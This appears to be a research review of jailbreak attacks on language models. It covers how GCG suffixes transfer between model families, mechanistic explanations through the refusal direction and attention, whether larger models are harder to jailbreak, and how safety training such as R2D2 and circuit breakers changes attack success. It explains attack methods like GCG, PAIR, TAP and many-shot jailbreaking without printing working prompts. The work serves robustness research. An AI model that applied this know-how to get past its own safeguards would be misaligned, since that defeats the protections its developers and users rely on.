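Within the Qwen3 family, adversarial suffixes optimized on one model succeeded on others roughly 25% to 36% of the time, or slightly less on the Thinking version, which reasons at length before it acts. Outside the family, they almost always failed. Universal suffixes, which are optimized for many tasks, were less effective than single-task suffixes on the model they were optimized on, but more effective on every larger Qwen model. On Qwen3 32B, they kept about 76% of their original success rate, compared with 40% for single-task suffixes. Optimizing for many tasks may prevent a suffix from relying on quirks of one prompt and one model.

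Part of the drop from the source to the larger models comes from the study's design. Hofer and colleagues selected combinations on which the attack had already succeeded against Qwen3 4B. Over the full set of 80 combinations, GCG succeeded against that model only 23% to 24% of the time. The transfer rates may also include some successes that didn't depend on the optimized strings, because the planted instruction itself is in plain English. On tasks set in the messaging app Slack, a plain instruction alone worked on Qwen3 4B about 25% of the time. The researchers do not subtract such a baseline for the larger models.

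The near-zero scores on GPT-5 are again only lower bounds. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly against GPT-5, a universal attack succeeded in 4.7% of attempts. When they repeated the search four times, it worked at least once on 30% of the combinations.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran a smaller jailbreak test in 2026, using Qwen3 8B as a stand-in for a closed target. Suffixes optimized for ten GCG steps on a source model succeeded against it 15% of the time on HarmBench behaviors. Success rose quickly over the first few steps and then leveled off. The researchers take this as a sign that more computation would not have helped, but ten steps is very few for GCG.

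It is not entirely clear which source model the researchers used. They name Tulu3 8B DPO, a model built on Llama 3.1, in their methods section, but Qwen2.5 0.5B in the results and captions. Qwen is more likely, because a search on a much smaller model would explain the transfer attack's efficiency. By the researchers' measure, it gained about five times as much risk per unit of computation as GCG run directly on the Tulu model, even though it succeeded less than a third as often.

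The discrepancy affects how to interpret the 15%. If the source was Qwen2.5 0.5B, the suffixes transferred to a newer and much larger model from the same developer. If it was Tulu3, they transferred between models of equal size from different families, which would be evidence against the sharp family boundary that Hofer and colleagues found.

### Possible explanations

The oldest explanation for why suffixes transfer better to some models than others is similarity between the source and the target. Zou and colleagues found that their suffixes worked much better on GPT models than on Claude. They suggested that this might be because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's outputs and so might have inherited some of its weaknesses. Their data only partly fit this explanation. The Vicuna suffixes worked almost as well on PaLM 2 as on GPT-3.5, although the eight replies per prompt raised PaLM 2's score.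 Claude 2 also resisted nearly every attack in HarmBench, including those like PAIR that search against the target itself, so its low transfer score may have little to do with how different it was from Vicuna.

Another possibility is that GCG overfits to the source models. Zou and colleagues found that stopping the search before 500 steps sometimes improved transfer, perhaps because the later steps exploited details specific to those models. Overfitting would also help explain why researchers often optimize on several models at once, since a string that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

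Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models for an explanation of transfer. They used four small or older open models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. For each of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviors, they ran GCG 100 times with different random starting points, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tested each suffix on the other 99 behaviors, for 990,000 combinations per model.

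Their analysis relies on activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. Averaging the activations for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones gives a refusal direction, v. Earlier research had found that adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes it refuse harmful ones less often. If a(p) is the activation for a request p, and p + s is the same request with suffix s, the suffix's push away from refusal is

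push = ⟨a(p), v⟩ − ⟨a(p + s), v⟩

The inner product in angle brackets measures how far an activation points along v. A large positive push means the model's activation for the harmful request has become much more like its activation for a harmless one.

The push was the most consistent predictor of success on new requests. Increasing it by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2, with the other measures at their averages. The new request's similarity in meaning to the original mattered very little, so a suffix made for a request about malware could work about as well on one about fraud.

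Ball and colleagues also tested the idea by changing GCG to favor suffixes with a larger push. The best of six settings raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% over 20 requests. Stronger settings made the attack worse than ordinary GCG. The improvement supports a causal role for the push, but it was small, and choosing the best setting probably exaggerates it.

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests within one model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than Qwen2.5's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. A larger push again predicted success for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, but too few suffixes worked the other way for a useful analysis.

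The push only partly explains why a suffix that GCG found on Llama 3.2 also works on Qwen. A suffix that weakens Qwen's refusal signal would be expected to succeed, because the signal is closely tied to whether the model refuses. It remains unclear why a string optimized on Llama would weaken that signal at all. Perhaps models trained on similar text come to represent harmful requests in similar ways, but a test on one pair of models cannot establish that.

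In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how suffixes made for one request work on others. They made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. They traced the effect to attention, the mechanism by which a model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The flow from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the reply was critical, and blocking it almost always stopped the jailbreak.

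Suffixes that worked on many requests dominated those last tokens especially strongly and reduced the influence of the harmful request itself. When Ben-Tov and colleagues rewarded this dominance during the search, the suffixes worked on up to five times as many requests in some cases. Suppressing it at least halved the attack's success. These experiments are stronger causal evidence than a correlation, but they too concern transfer between requests rather than between models. Different models have different formatting tokens, so a suffix that dominates one model's tokens may not dominate another's.

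The uneven transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen suggests that similarity is not the whole explanation. Similarity is symmetric, so on its own it would predict about equal transfer in both directions. Qwen was also easier to jailbreak in general. A suffix strong enough to jailbreak a resistant model may be more than strong enough for a weaker one, while a suffix optimized on the weaker model may not be strong enough to work on the resistant one.

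### When similarity looks like robustness

Suppose two families are equally robust, and white-box GCG succeeds on 50% of behaviors against either. Suffixes optimized on a small model in family A might succeed 30% of the time on a larger model in A and 5% on a model in B. Family B would then look six times as robust, but a tester who optimized them on a small model in B might find the opposite.

In HarmBench, Qwen 7B was more vulnerable than Orca 2 7B to white-box GCG with separate suffixes (59.2% vs. 46.0% attack success), but less vulnerable to transferred suffixes (38.3% vs. 60.1%). Orca 2 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, as are both Vicuna models on which the suffixes were optimized, so shared ancestry may have helped the suffixes transfer. It is probably not the only reason, because Orca already complied with 39% of plain requests, compared with 13% for Qwen, and the transferred suffixes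 raised Qwen's score slightly more than Orca's.

The same problem affects comparisons of size. Hofer and colleagues found that success fell with model size among the Qwen3 models, and they suggest that larger models are modestly more robust. But their source was the smallest model, so each larger target also differed more from the source in size. A test with the 235B model as the source could show whether success falls with the target's size or with its difference in size from the source. In HarmBench, where all the sources came from outside the Qwen family, transferred suffixes succeeded on 38.3% of behaviors against Qwen 7B, 38.8% against 14B and 36.2% against 72B. HarmBench tested older models with a different attack, but the nearly constant success rates are a reason not to attribute the Qwen3 decline to size alone.

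Hofer and colleagues conclude that the gap between families comes mainly from differences in architecture and training rather than scale. Results on the larger Qwen3 models support the view that scale alone does not stop transfer. However, all four targets outside the Qwen family were closed commercial models, whose safety training probably differs from Qwen's in many ways. Without a small open model from another family, the test cannot distinguish whether suffixes transferred less well to these targets because they differ from the source model or because they are more robust in general. Hofer and colleagues also used only one source model, and they acknowledge that optimizing on several might improve transfer across families.

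A better design would use sources of several sizes from several families and report results for every pair of source and target. It would list each transfer score with the success rate on the source and the rate for plain requests. Comparisons between open and closed models don't have to rely on transfer, because attacks that need no weights can be optimized directly against each target. Hofer and colleagues did this with their universal TAP attack, which succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3 4B and 4.7% on GPT-5. That gap is much better evidence of GPT-5's greater robustness than the failure of suffixes made for Qwen.

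## Are larger models in the same family harder to jailbreak?

Larger models in the same family were harder to jailbreak in some tests, easier in others and about the same in several. In one of the first large tests, the effect of size depended on how Anthropic had trained the models. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get harmful replies from these models, and collected 38,961 attempts on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

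Each model size came in four versions. The plain version had no safety measures, and the prompted version had a prompt with 14 examples of good behavior. The rejection sampling version generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The last version was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

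The scoring model rated the RLHF models' worst replies as less harmful as size increased, while the other three versions showed no trend. However, the workers' ratings of their own success, from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend with size for any version.

The workers' ratings were noisy enough that they could easily have hidden a modest effect of size. When three reviewers rated a sample of the same conversations, their agreement with each other and the original worker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scoring model was not a neutral measure, because RLHF had trained the models to do well on it. Ganguli and colleagues also used a larger scoring model to train each larger chat model, so the training signal may have improved with size. The 2022 result is therefore weak evidence that size helps, and it applies only to models with one kind of safety training.

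### HarmBench and the claim that size does not matter

Two years later, Mazeika and colleagues concluded from HarmBench that robustness is independent of model size. They found no correlation between the two within six model families, whose models ranged from 7B to 70B. Robustness differed much more between families, which they took as a sign that training data and methods matter far more than size. The table shows PAIR's success rates over the 400 text behaviors.

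| Model family | 7B | 13B or 14B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9.3% | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| Baichuan 2 | 37.3% | 52.3% | – |
| Qwen | 50.2% | 46.0% | 46.3% |
| Koala | 49.0% | 52.8% | – |
| Vicuna | 53.5% | 47.5% | – |
| Orca 2 | 57.3% | 55.8% | – |

PAIR's success rate was higher on the largest model than on the smallest in three families and lower in the other three. Within a family, the most and least robust models differ by an average of 6 percentage points. Family averages range from 13% for Llama 2 to 57% for Orca 2, a difference of 44 points, so family seems to matter about seven times as much as size.

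Most of that range comes from Llama 2. Without it, the family averages run only from 45% to 57%, a 12-point range that is smaller than the 15-point gap between the two Baichuan models. The results clearly show that Llama 2 differed from the other families, but they are much weaker evidence that family matters more than size in general. Size does not explain why Llama 2 stood out, since Vicuna and Orca 2 are fine-tuned from the same pretrained models at the same sizes.

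The Baichuan gap may be due more to PAIR than to model size. Under the similar TAP attack, the two models scored 51.0% and 54.8%, and under GCG they were less than a point apart.

The overall scores also mask some effects of size. PAIR's success rate against Qwen on copyright behaviors, where ability matters, rose from 5% at 7B to 10% at 14B and 20% at 72B. On the other behaviors, it fell from 65% to 58% and then 55%. Qwen's nearly flat overall scores therefore combine a modest gain in robustness with a gain in ability that raises attack success on copyright behaviors.

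Llama 2 shows the opposite pattern on contextual behaviors, which come with background material. PAIR's success rate on these was 19% at 7B, 21% at 13B and 36% at 70B, while for Qwen it fell from 80% to 71% and then 56% as model size increased. GCG also succeeded most often on the largest Llama 2 model, at 68% compared with 58% for the two smaller ones, but TAP's success rates were almost equal at all three sizes. The two families with a model of about 70B thus show different trends. HarmBench is therefore evidence that size has no consistent effect on robustness, but weaker evidence that it has no effect at all.

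### How small an effect could these tests detect?

A test can miss a real effect of size if it has too few behaviors. If a tester measures success rates p₁ and p₂ for two models on n behaviors each, the 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly

±1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

When success rates are near 50%, the margin is about 7 points with 400 behaviors and about 14 points with the 100 behaviors in JailbreakBench.

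With 400 behaviors per model, a true gap of 10 points would be statistically significant about 80% of the time, but a true gap of 5 points only about 30% of the time. Detecting the smaller gap 80% of the time would take nearly 1,600 behaviors per model. HarmBench could therefore have missed differences of a few points in every family with more than one size.

These figures treat the two sets of results as independent samples. Testers normally try to elicit the same behaviors from both models, so they can compare the models one behavior at a time. This usually reduces the error, because a behavior that is hard to elicit from one model is often hard to elicit from the other.

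The formula covers only the choice of behaviors, not the randomness in training or in attacks such as PAIR and GCG. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared how vulnerable models with 150 million to 1 billion parameters were to each prompt. For a typical pair of 1B models trained with the same recipe, the correlation was 0.81 after correcting for measurement error, so the two were mostly but not entirely vulnerable to the same prompts.

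Developers usually release one model at each size, so a tester cannot tell how much of the difference between a 7B and a 70B model comes from size and how much from random variation between training runs. Separating the two would require testing several models at each size rather than more behaviors, and training several is affordable only for small models.

### Tests on many sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of model sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used ten models from the Pythia research family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of their tests used classifiers, because the smallest models cannot hold a useful conversation. To make each classifier, they replaced the part of the model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned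 the model on 20,000 examples of a task.

There were six tasks:

- detecting spam
- deciding whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two replies
- choosing the less harmful of two replies
- checking whether two passwords match
- deciding which of two words is longer

Each attack added a short string to the input and succeeded if it changed a correct answer into a wrong one. This meant nobody had to judge whether a reply was harmful, and mistakes a model made without an attack did not count.

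Before any safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust, and the effect of size varied by task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, Pythia was more vulnerable at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million, and size made no clear difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

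Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5's chat versions on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with GPT-4o as the judge. GCG's success rate fell with every increase in model size. This rate covers only requests that the model had refused before the attack, about 56% of them for the smallest model and 98% for the largest. Including the requests that models answered without an attack would probably have made the larger models' advantage even bigger.

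Howe and colleagues think the trend was steadier here because the chat models had received safety training, and larger models learn more from each safety example. They didn't test chat models without safety training, so this explanation depends on a separate experiment with the classifiers.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

In that experiment, Howe and colleagues gave classifiers of different sizes repeated rounds of adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current version of the model, added 200 examples of successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of every size.

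Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. Training on one example takes computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so if a model is ten times larger and needs half as many examples, its training still takes about five times as much computation. The larger model therefore has the advantage when attack examples, rather than computing power, are scarce. Larger models that were more robust at the start kept their lead during adversarial training but did not extend it.

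The researchers then tested the models on attacks that differed from those used in training. Models of all sizes trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix without using gradients. When the researchers moved GCG's string slightly, from the end of the input to 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted a string placed at the beginning.

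Larger models did not always generalize better. Training only on random strings lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but it helped larger models less.

Howe and colleagues also compared attack and defense by calculating how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size they tested, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed, so the attacker had the advantage. That advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that very large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. They extrapolated this from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and the figure they base it on covers only spam detection.

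### Does a larger model take more work to jailbreak?

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat models on 200 HarmBench behaviors and measured both the attacker's computation and the success rate. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the behaviors with the 7B model as with the 0.5B model. They describe the larger models as more resistant to GCG.

Much of that increase arises because larger targets take more computation to run. Testing a candidate suffix takes about 14 times as much computation on a 7B model as on a 0.5B model, so an attack would take about 14 times as much on the 7B model even if it needed the same number of steps. Dividing the computation by the number of parameters, as in the third column below, removes most of this effect.

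| Qwen2.5 model | GCG compute to 50% success (TFLOPs) | The same per billion parameters | GCG success in 10 steps | PAIR success in 10 steps | Template success in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.0 | 40 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3B | 173.7 | 58 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| 7B | 399.7 | 57 | 73% | 97% | 94% |

The computation used per parameter rose by about 45% from 0.5B to 3B and then stayed the same. The 20-fold increase in total computation is therefore roughly a 14-fold increase in the computation needed to run the model, multiplied by a 1.4-fold increase in the work the attack required. The second factor could be closer to two, because the totals seem to include some computation for the judge, which does not grow with the target. Either way, most of the 20-fold increase would have occurred even if all three models had been equally easy to jailbreak.

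An attacker who has to use GCG still needs more computation against a larger model. But the computation for templates, the attack that requires the least, rose less than threefold, from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs.

The success rates are better evidence that size helped against GCG. After ten steps, GCG had succeeded on 99% of behaviors against the 0.5B model and 73% against the 7B model, and the compute needed to run each model cannot explain that gap. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding for the same family. Both tests used a fairly limited attack, with ten steps in one and a ten-token suffix in the other. In HarmBench, GCG's success rate did not fall with size in either Llama 2 (32.5%, 30.0% and 37.5%) or the two Qwen models it could run on (59.2% and 62.9%). Larger size may slow GCG down without stopping a longer search, although HarmBench also used different models and judges.

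PAIR and templates already had success rates close to 100% after ten steps, so their results don't rule out an effect of model size. If a single template attempt succeeded 70% of the time against a small model and 50% against a large one, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time against both.

### A steep decline in newer models

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, November 2026) did find a large difference with one attempt per prompt. Pal sent 400 harmful requests to each of 12 models, first as written and then inside published jailbreak templates. The last column subtracts replies that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer, on the assumption that the judge wrongly counted all of them as successes.

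| Model | Plain request | With template | With template, minus unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |

With 400 prompts, the margin of error for a single success rate is at most 5 points, so chance cannot explain a fall from 51.2% to 12.6%. The larger models also refused more of the plain requests. Templates multiplied the odds of success by 6 to 18 for every model in the study, which suggests that much of the larger models' advantage was already present without a template.

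The subtraction in the last column is deliberately harsh, because some unclear replies may have contained harmful content. It removes almost all of the difference between the 0.5B and 7B Qwen models but leaves a gap of nearly 28 points between 7B and 72B. Most of the remaining decline in the Llama family is also between the small models and the 70B model.

That is also where Pal changed how the models ran. The small models ran on Pal's own setup, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and most sampled tokens with some randomness. The large ones ran on commercial services with the providers' default settings, and possibly with filters. Pal acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size, and that running one model both ways would have been the decisive check. The Llama comparison also combines two generations of models.

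Pal suggests several reasons why the results differ from HarmBench's, including that the attacks were fixed templates rather than optimized prompts and that the models included much smaller ones. HarmBench's data make both reasons less convincing, because Mazeika and colleagues also tested handwritten templates from the same collection Pal used. Excluding copyright requests, those templates succeeded against the original Qwen models 32% of the time at 7B and 45% at 72B. Pal found that the success rate of similar attacks fell steeply over almost the same range of sizes.

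The remaining explanations are that the models ran differently and that training changed between the original Qwen and Qwen2.5. If larger models learn more from safety training, as Howe and colleagues believe, better safety training could have produced a size trend that was absent in the earlier generation. Pal's data are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it.

Two other models in Pal's study show how poorly size alone predicts robustness. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a jailbreak success rate of 25.4%, less than half that of Llama 3.2 3B. It was the only small model in the study known to choose its most probable token every time, which may have lowered its rate. Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters in total, had a rate of 41.0%, but it uses only about 13 billion for each token, so it is not obvious which number should count as its size.

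### Why seven models cannot settle the question

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 250 prompts each. The rank correlation between size and attack success rate was −0.64, meaning that larger models tended to be more robust. The p-value was 0.12, so if size had no effect, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 12% of the time. The researchers conclude that size does not significantly predict robustness, but in places they say that it does not predict robustness at all.

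A correlation of −0.64 would be strong if it were accurate, but with seven models it is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.94 to +0.22. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a very strong benefit from size to a slight disadvantage. With seven models, a correlation has to be about −0.79 or stronger to be significant. If the true value were −0.64, a study of seven models would reach significance only about a quarter of the time, and it would take around 17 models to do so 80% of the time.

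The 250 prompts make each model's score more precise, but the graph still has only seven points. The models also came from five developers, so their training differed along with their size. The jailbreak success rate was 62.0% for Mistral 7B and 29.2% for Qwen2.5 7B, although the two models are about the same size. Even a significant correlation between size and success rate would not have shown whether larger models in the same family are harder to jailbreak.

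The judge is also a weakness because nobody has validated it against human labels yet. Under a cruder judge based on refusal phrases and reply length, Llama 3.1 8B fell from second-best to last. The correlation is still about −0.63 with that judge's scores, but this agreement doesn't make up for the small sample.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *JailBound* that medium-sized models were the most vulnerable in three families. They tested 46 models in all. For each open model, they optimized attacks separately by adjusting the numerical representation of a prompt and converting it back into text. The success rate peaked at 14B for Qwen2.5, 9B for Qwen3.5 and 12B for Gemma.

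One possible reason is that a small model cannot follow a complicated attack, while a large one can follow it but is also better at recognizing harmful intent. Wu and colleagues raise a similar possibility but did not test it, and they warn against treating the peaks as evidence of a particular threshold. The Qwen2.5 peak could also have arisen because the researchers used a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B to generate the starting prompts for their attacks, and those prompts may have worked better on the model most similar to it. That would not explain the peaks in the other two families.

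A test with only two sizes would miss this kind of pattern. Comparing a small Gemma model with the 12B version would suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, while comparing the 12B version with a larger one would suggest the opposite.

### Attacks that work better on larger models

Some attacks depend on abilities that tend to be stronger in larger models. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) tested an attack called POATE, which uses contrasting questions to get a model to reason its way to harmful content. The larger versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and GPT-4o were all more vulnerable than the smaller ones, with average success rates 8 to 12 points higher, depending on the set of requests. The researchers attribute this to the larger models' better instruction-following, which helps them carry out the steps the attack requires.

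Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, relies on a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, but the model must have a long context window, meaning it can take in a lot of text at once.

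*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that the attack's effect follows a power law, and reproduced this result on Llama 3.1 8B. If n is the number of examples and p(n) is the probability the model gives to the harmful reply, then

−log p(n) ≈ C·n^(−α)

where C and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the type of request. Every doubling of n reduces the left side by the same percentage, so the harmful reply keeps getting more probable as the prompt gets longer. A larger α means that the model picks up the pattern from fewer examples. The same ability makes a model more useful for ordinary work, where people often show it a few examples of what they want.

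Howe and colleagues cite this research as evidence that attacks based on examples often work better on larger models with longer context windows. They found the opposite with GCG on Qwen2.5's chat models, so larger models in a family could be more resistant to GCG but less resistant to example-based attacks.

It is unclear how much of the effect comes from the number of parameters. A model with a longer context window can take in more examples, which strengthens the attack even if the model learns no faster from each one. Howe and colleagues also suggest that models built for long contexts may be more susceptible in general. To isolate the effect of size, testers would have to give the same number of examples to small and large models with equally long context windows and similar safety training.

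## How much of the difference between models comes from safety training?

Safety training can change a model's attack success rate by 40 percentage points or more, but the effect depends heavily on the attack. In one recent test, safety training made a model easier to jailbreak with GCG. The best evidence comes from comparing models built on the same pretrained (base) model. Differences between model families are much weaker evidence of training's effect.

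### Why gaps between families are weak evidence

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from the gaps between families in HarmBench that training data and methods matter far more for robustness than model size. But families differ in many ways, including pretraining data, architecture, default system prompt and how much effort the developer put into safety, and any of these could produce a gap.

Developers' descriptions of their training do not predict HarmBench scores very well. Baichuan 2's developers filtered its pretraining data, had testers look for failures, and used reinforcement learning with a reward for harmlessness. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on conversations with closed models such as GPT-4. Yet the TAP attack succeeded on 54.8% of behaviors against the 13B version of both models, and the GCG attack succeeded on 62.3% against Baichuan 2 and 67.0% against Vicuna. These scores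 don't rule out that Baichuan 2's safety training helped, because nobody tested the same model without it.

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 models resisted most attacks better than DeepSeek models. The paper attributes this to OpenAI's training on human feedback and its extensive red teaming, but it did not test either family without such training. The DeepSeek models were also distilled versions, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its larger R1 model. The gap could therefore reflect differences between several developers' models.

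One of the gaps may come from a copying error. The GPT scores in that study match HarmBench's 2024 test-set results on every attack the two have in common, except PAIR on the two GPT-4 models. For those, the study lists 22.5% and 22.3%, the same as its scores for transferred GCG suffixes, while HarmBench lists 39.4% and 33.8%. If the HarmBench figures are correct, PAIR succeeded slightly more often against the older GPT-4 model (39.4%) than against the largest DeepSeek model (36.7%).

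Testing more models does not isolate the effect of safety training if each developer uses its own method. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) compared 24 models and found that training method was the strongest single predictor of how easily someone can remove a model's refusals by editing its internals. The edit reduced refusals by a median of about 30 points in models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies, but by only 5 to 8 points in models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. However, the GRPO models were all from the Qwen3 family, so their resistance could come from GRPO or from something else about Qwen3. The two most resistant models were from Mistral, which has not disclosed how it trained them.

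Outsiders often cannot repeat a developer's training to check its effect. *STAR-1* (2025) notes that earlier work on teaching models to reason about safety policies had not provided concrete policies or datasets.

### Three models built on Llama 2 13B

HarmBench includes three chat models that different developers made from the same base, Llama 2 13B. The table shows attack success rates over the 400 text behaviors.

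| Model | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 2.8% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 14.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 19.8% | 67.0% | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| Orca 2 13B | 44.5% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 59.5% |

Under PAIR, the most and least robust of the three models are 41 points apart, almost as much as the 44-point range between family averages in HarmBench. Pretraining, which all three share, cannot explain this gap, and neither can architecture or size.

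The ranking fits what Mazeika and colleagues report about how the models were trained. Meta put its chat models through several rounds of manual red teaming and trained them on the results. Vicuna's developers did not do this, but the model could have learned some refusals from the conversations it was trained on. Orca 2's developers did not explicitly consider safety when they fine-tuned it.

Orca 2 does badly under PAIR mostly because it complies with so many plain requests. PAIR raised Orca 2's compliance rate by only 11 points, compared with 28 for Vicuna and 12 for Llama 2. Under GCG, Vicuna was the most vulnerable of the three, so even among models with the same base, the ranking depends partly on the attack.

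The 41-point difference reflects entire fine-tuning recipes. The three developers used different conversations, amounts of data and training methods for both instruction-following and safety, and their system prompts may also have differed. Safety training is the most obvious explanation for Llama 2's lead, but isolating its effect would require a version of Meta's chat model trained without the safety examples but otherwise identically.

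### Training against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues came closer to such a test with R2D2, a model they trained to resist GCG. They began with the pretrained version of Mistral 7B and attacked it throughout its fine-tuning, updating the attack prompts as the model changed.

The researchers kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 training steps, they drew eight prompts from the pool, improved each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then trained the model on the results. Every 50 steps they reset 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Reusing prompts saved computation. Optimizing eight new prompts at every step, or 4,000 in total, would have taken over 1,300 A100 GPU-hours at 20 minutes per prompt. The whole training run took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight A100s).

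The training minimizes a combination of two losses. Let x be an attack prompt, t the compliant opening that GCG targets, and r a fixed refusal. As before, f(t | x) is the probability the model gives to t after x.

L_away = −log(1 − f(t | x))

L_toward = −log f(r | x)

The away loss directly opposes GCG because it rises with the probability of the compliant opening. It is about 2.3 when that probability is 90% and about 0.01 when it is 1%. The toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable. A third loss, L_SFT, is computed on ordinary conversations and helps keep the model useful. Training minimizes the sum of all three.

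Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, which other developers had fine-tuned from the same base.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 65.8% | 14.2% | 51.6 |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 64.0 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 58.0 |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 10.8 |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 5.7 |

The training therefore lowered the attack success rate by 64 points under GCG but by less than 6 under TAP, and the TAP reduction could be due to chance. The results on plain requests help explain the difference. Zephyr complied with about two thirds of them, and TAP hardly improved on that. R2D2 refused most plain requests, but TAP raised the success rate from 14% to 61%, which undid nearly all of the protection.

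GCG did not fail completely, either. It succeeded on none of the 200 standard behaviors against R2D2, but on 21% of the contextual ones.

Zephyr is an imperfect control because it had no safety training. Some of R2D2's improvement may come from learning to refuse, which it might also have learned from plain harmful requests, without GCG. Zephyr also went through preference optimization after supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies), while R2D2 had only the supervised stage. A better control would be the same Mistral base model with the same refusal training but no attack prompts.

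The narrow protection matches earlier experience with image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that training on a fixed set of attacks quickly failed there. Researchers got meaningful robustness only by optimizing new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. R2D2 follows this approach but trained only against GCG.

### Training on internal representations

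Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* not to depend on a particular attack. They reasoned that a model's activations should look similar whenever it produces harmful text, whatever the prompt. Circuit breakers change those activations so that the model cannot easily continue the harmful text.

Let h(x) be the original model's activation for a text x, and h′(x) the activation of the model in training. The method uses one loss for harmful texts and another for harmless ones:

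L_reroute = max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x)))

L_retain = ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖

The cosine is 1 if the two activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Minimizing the first loss therefore turns the activation for harmful text away from its original direction, and the model tends to produce a refusal or nonsense instead of a harmful answer. The second loss keeps activations for harmless text close to the originals. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

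Zou and colleagues applied the method to chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Comparing each model before and after this extra training is a cleaner test of the effect of safety training than comparing R2D2 with Zephyr. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench behaviors.

| Attack | Mistral 7B before | Mistral 7B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
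| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
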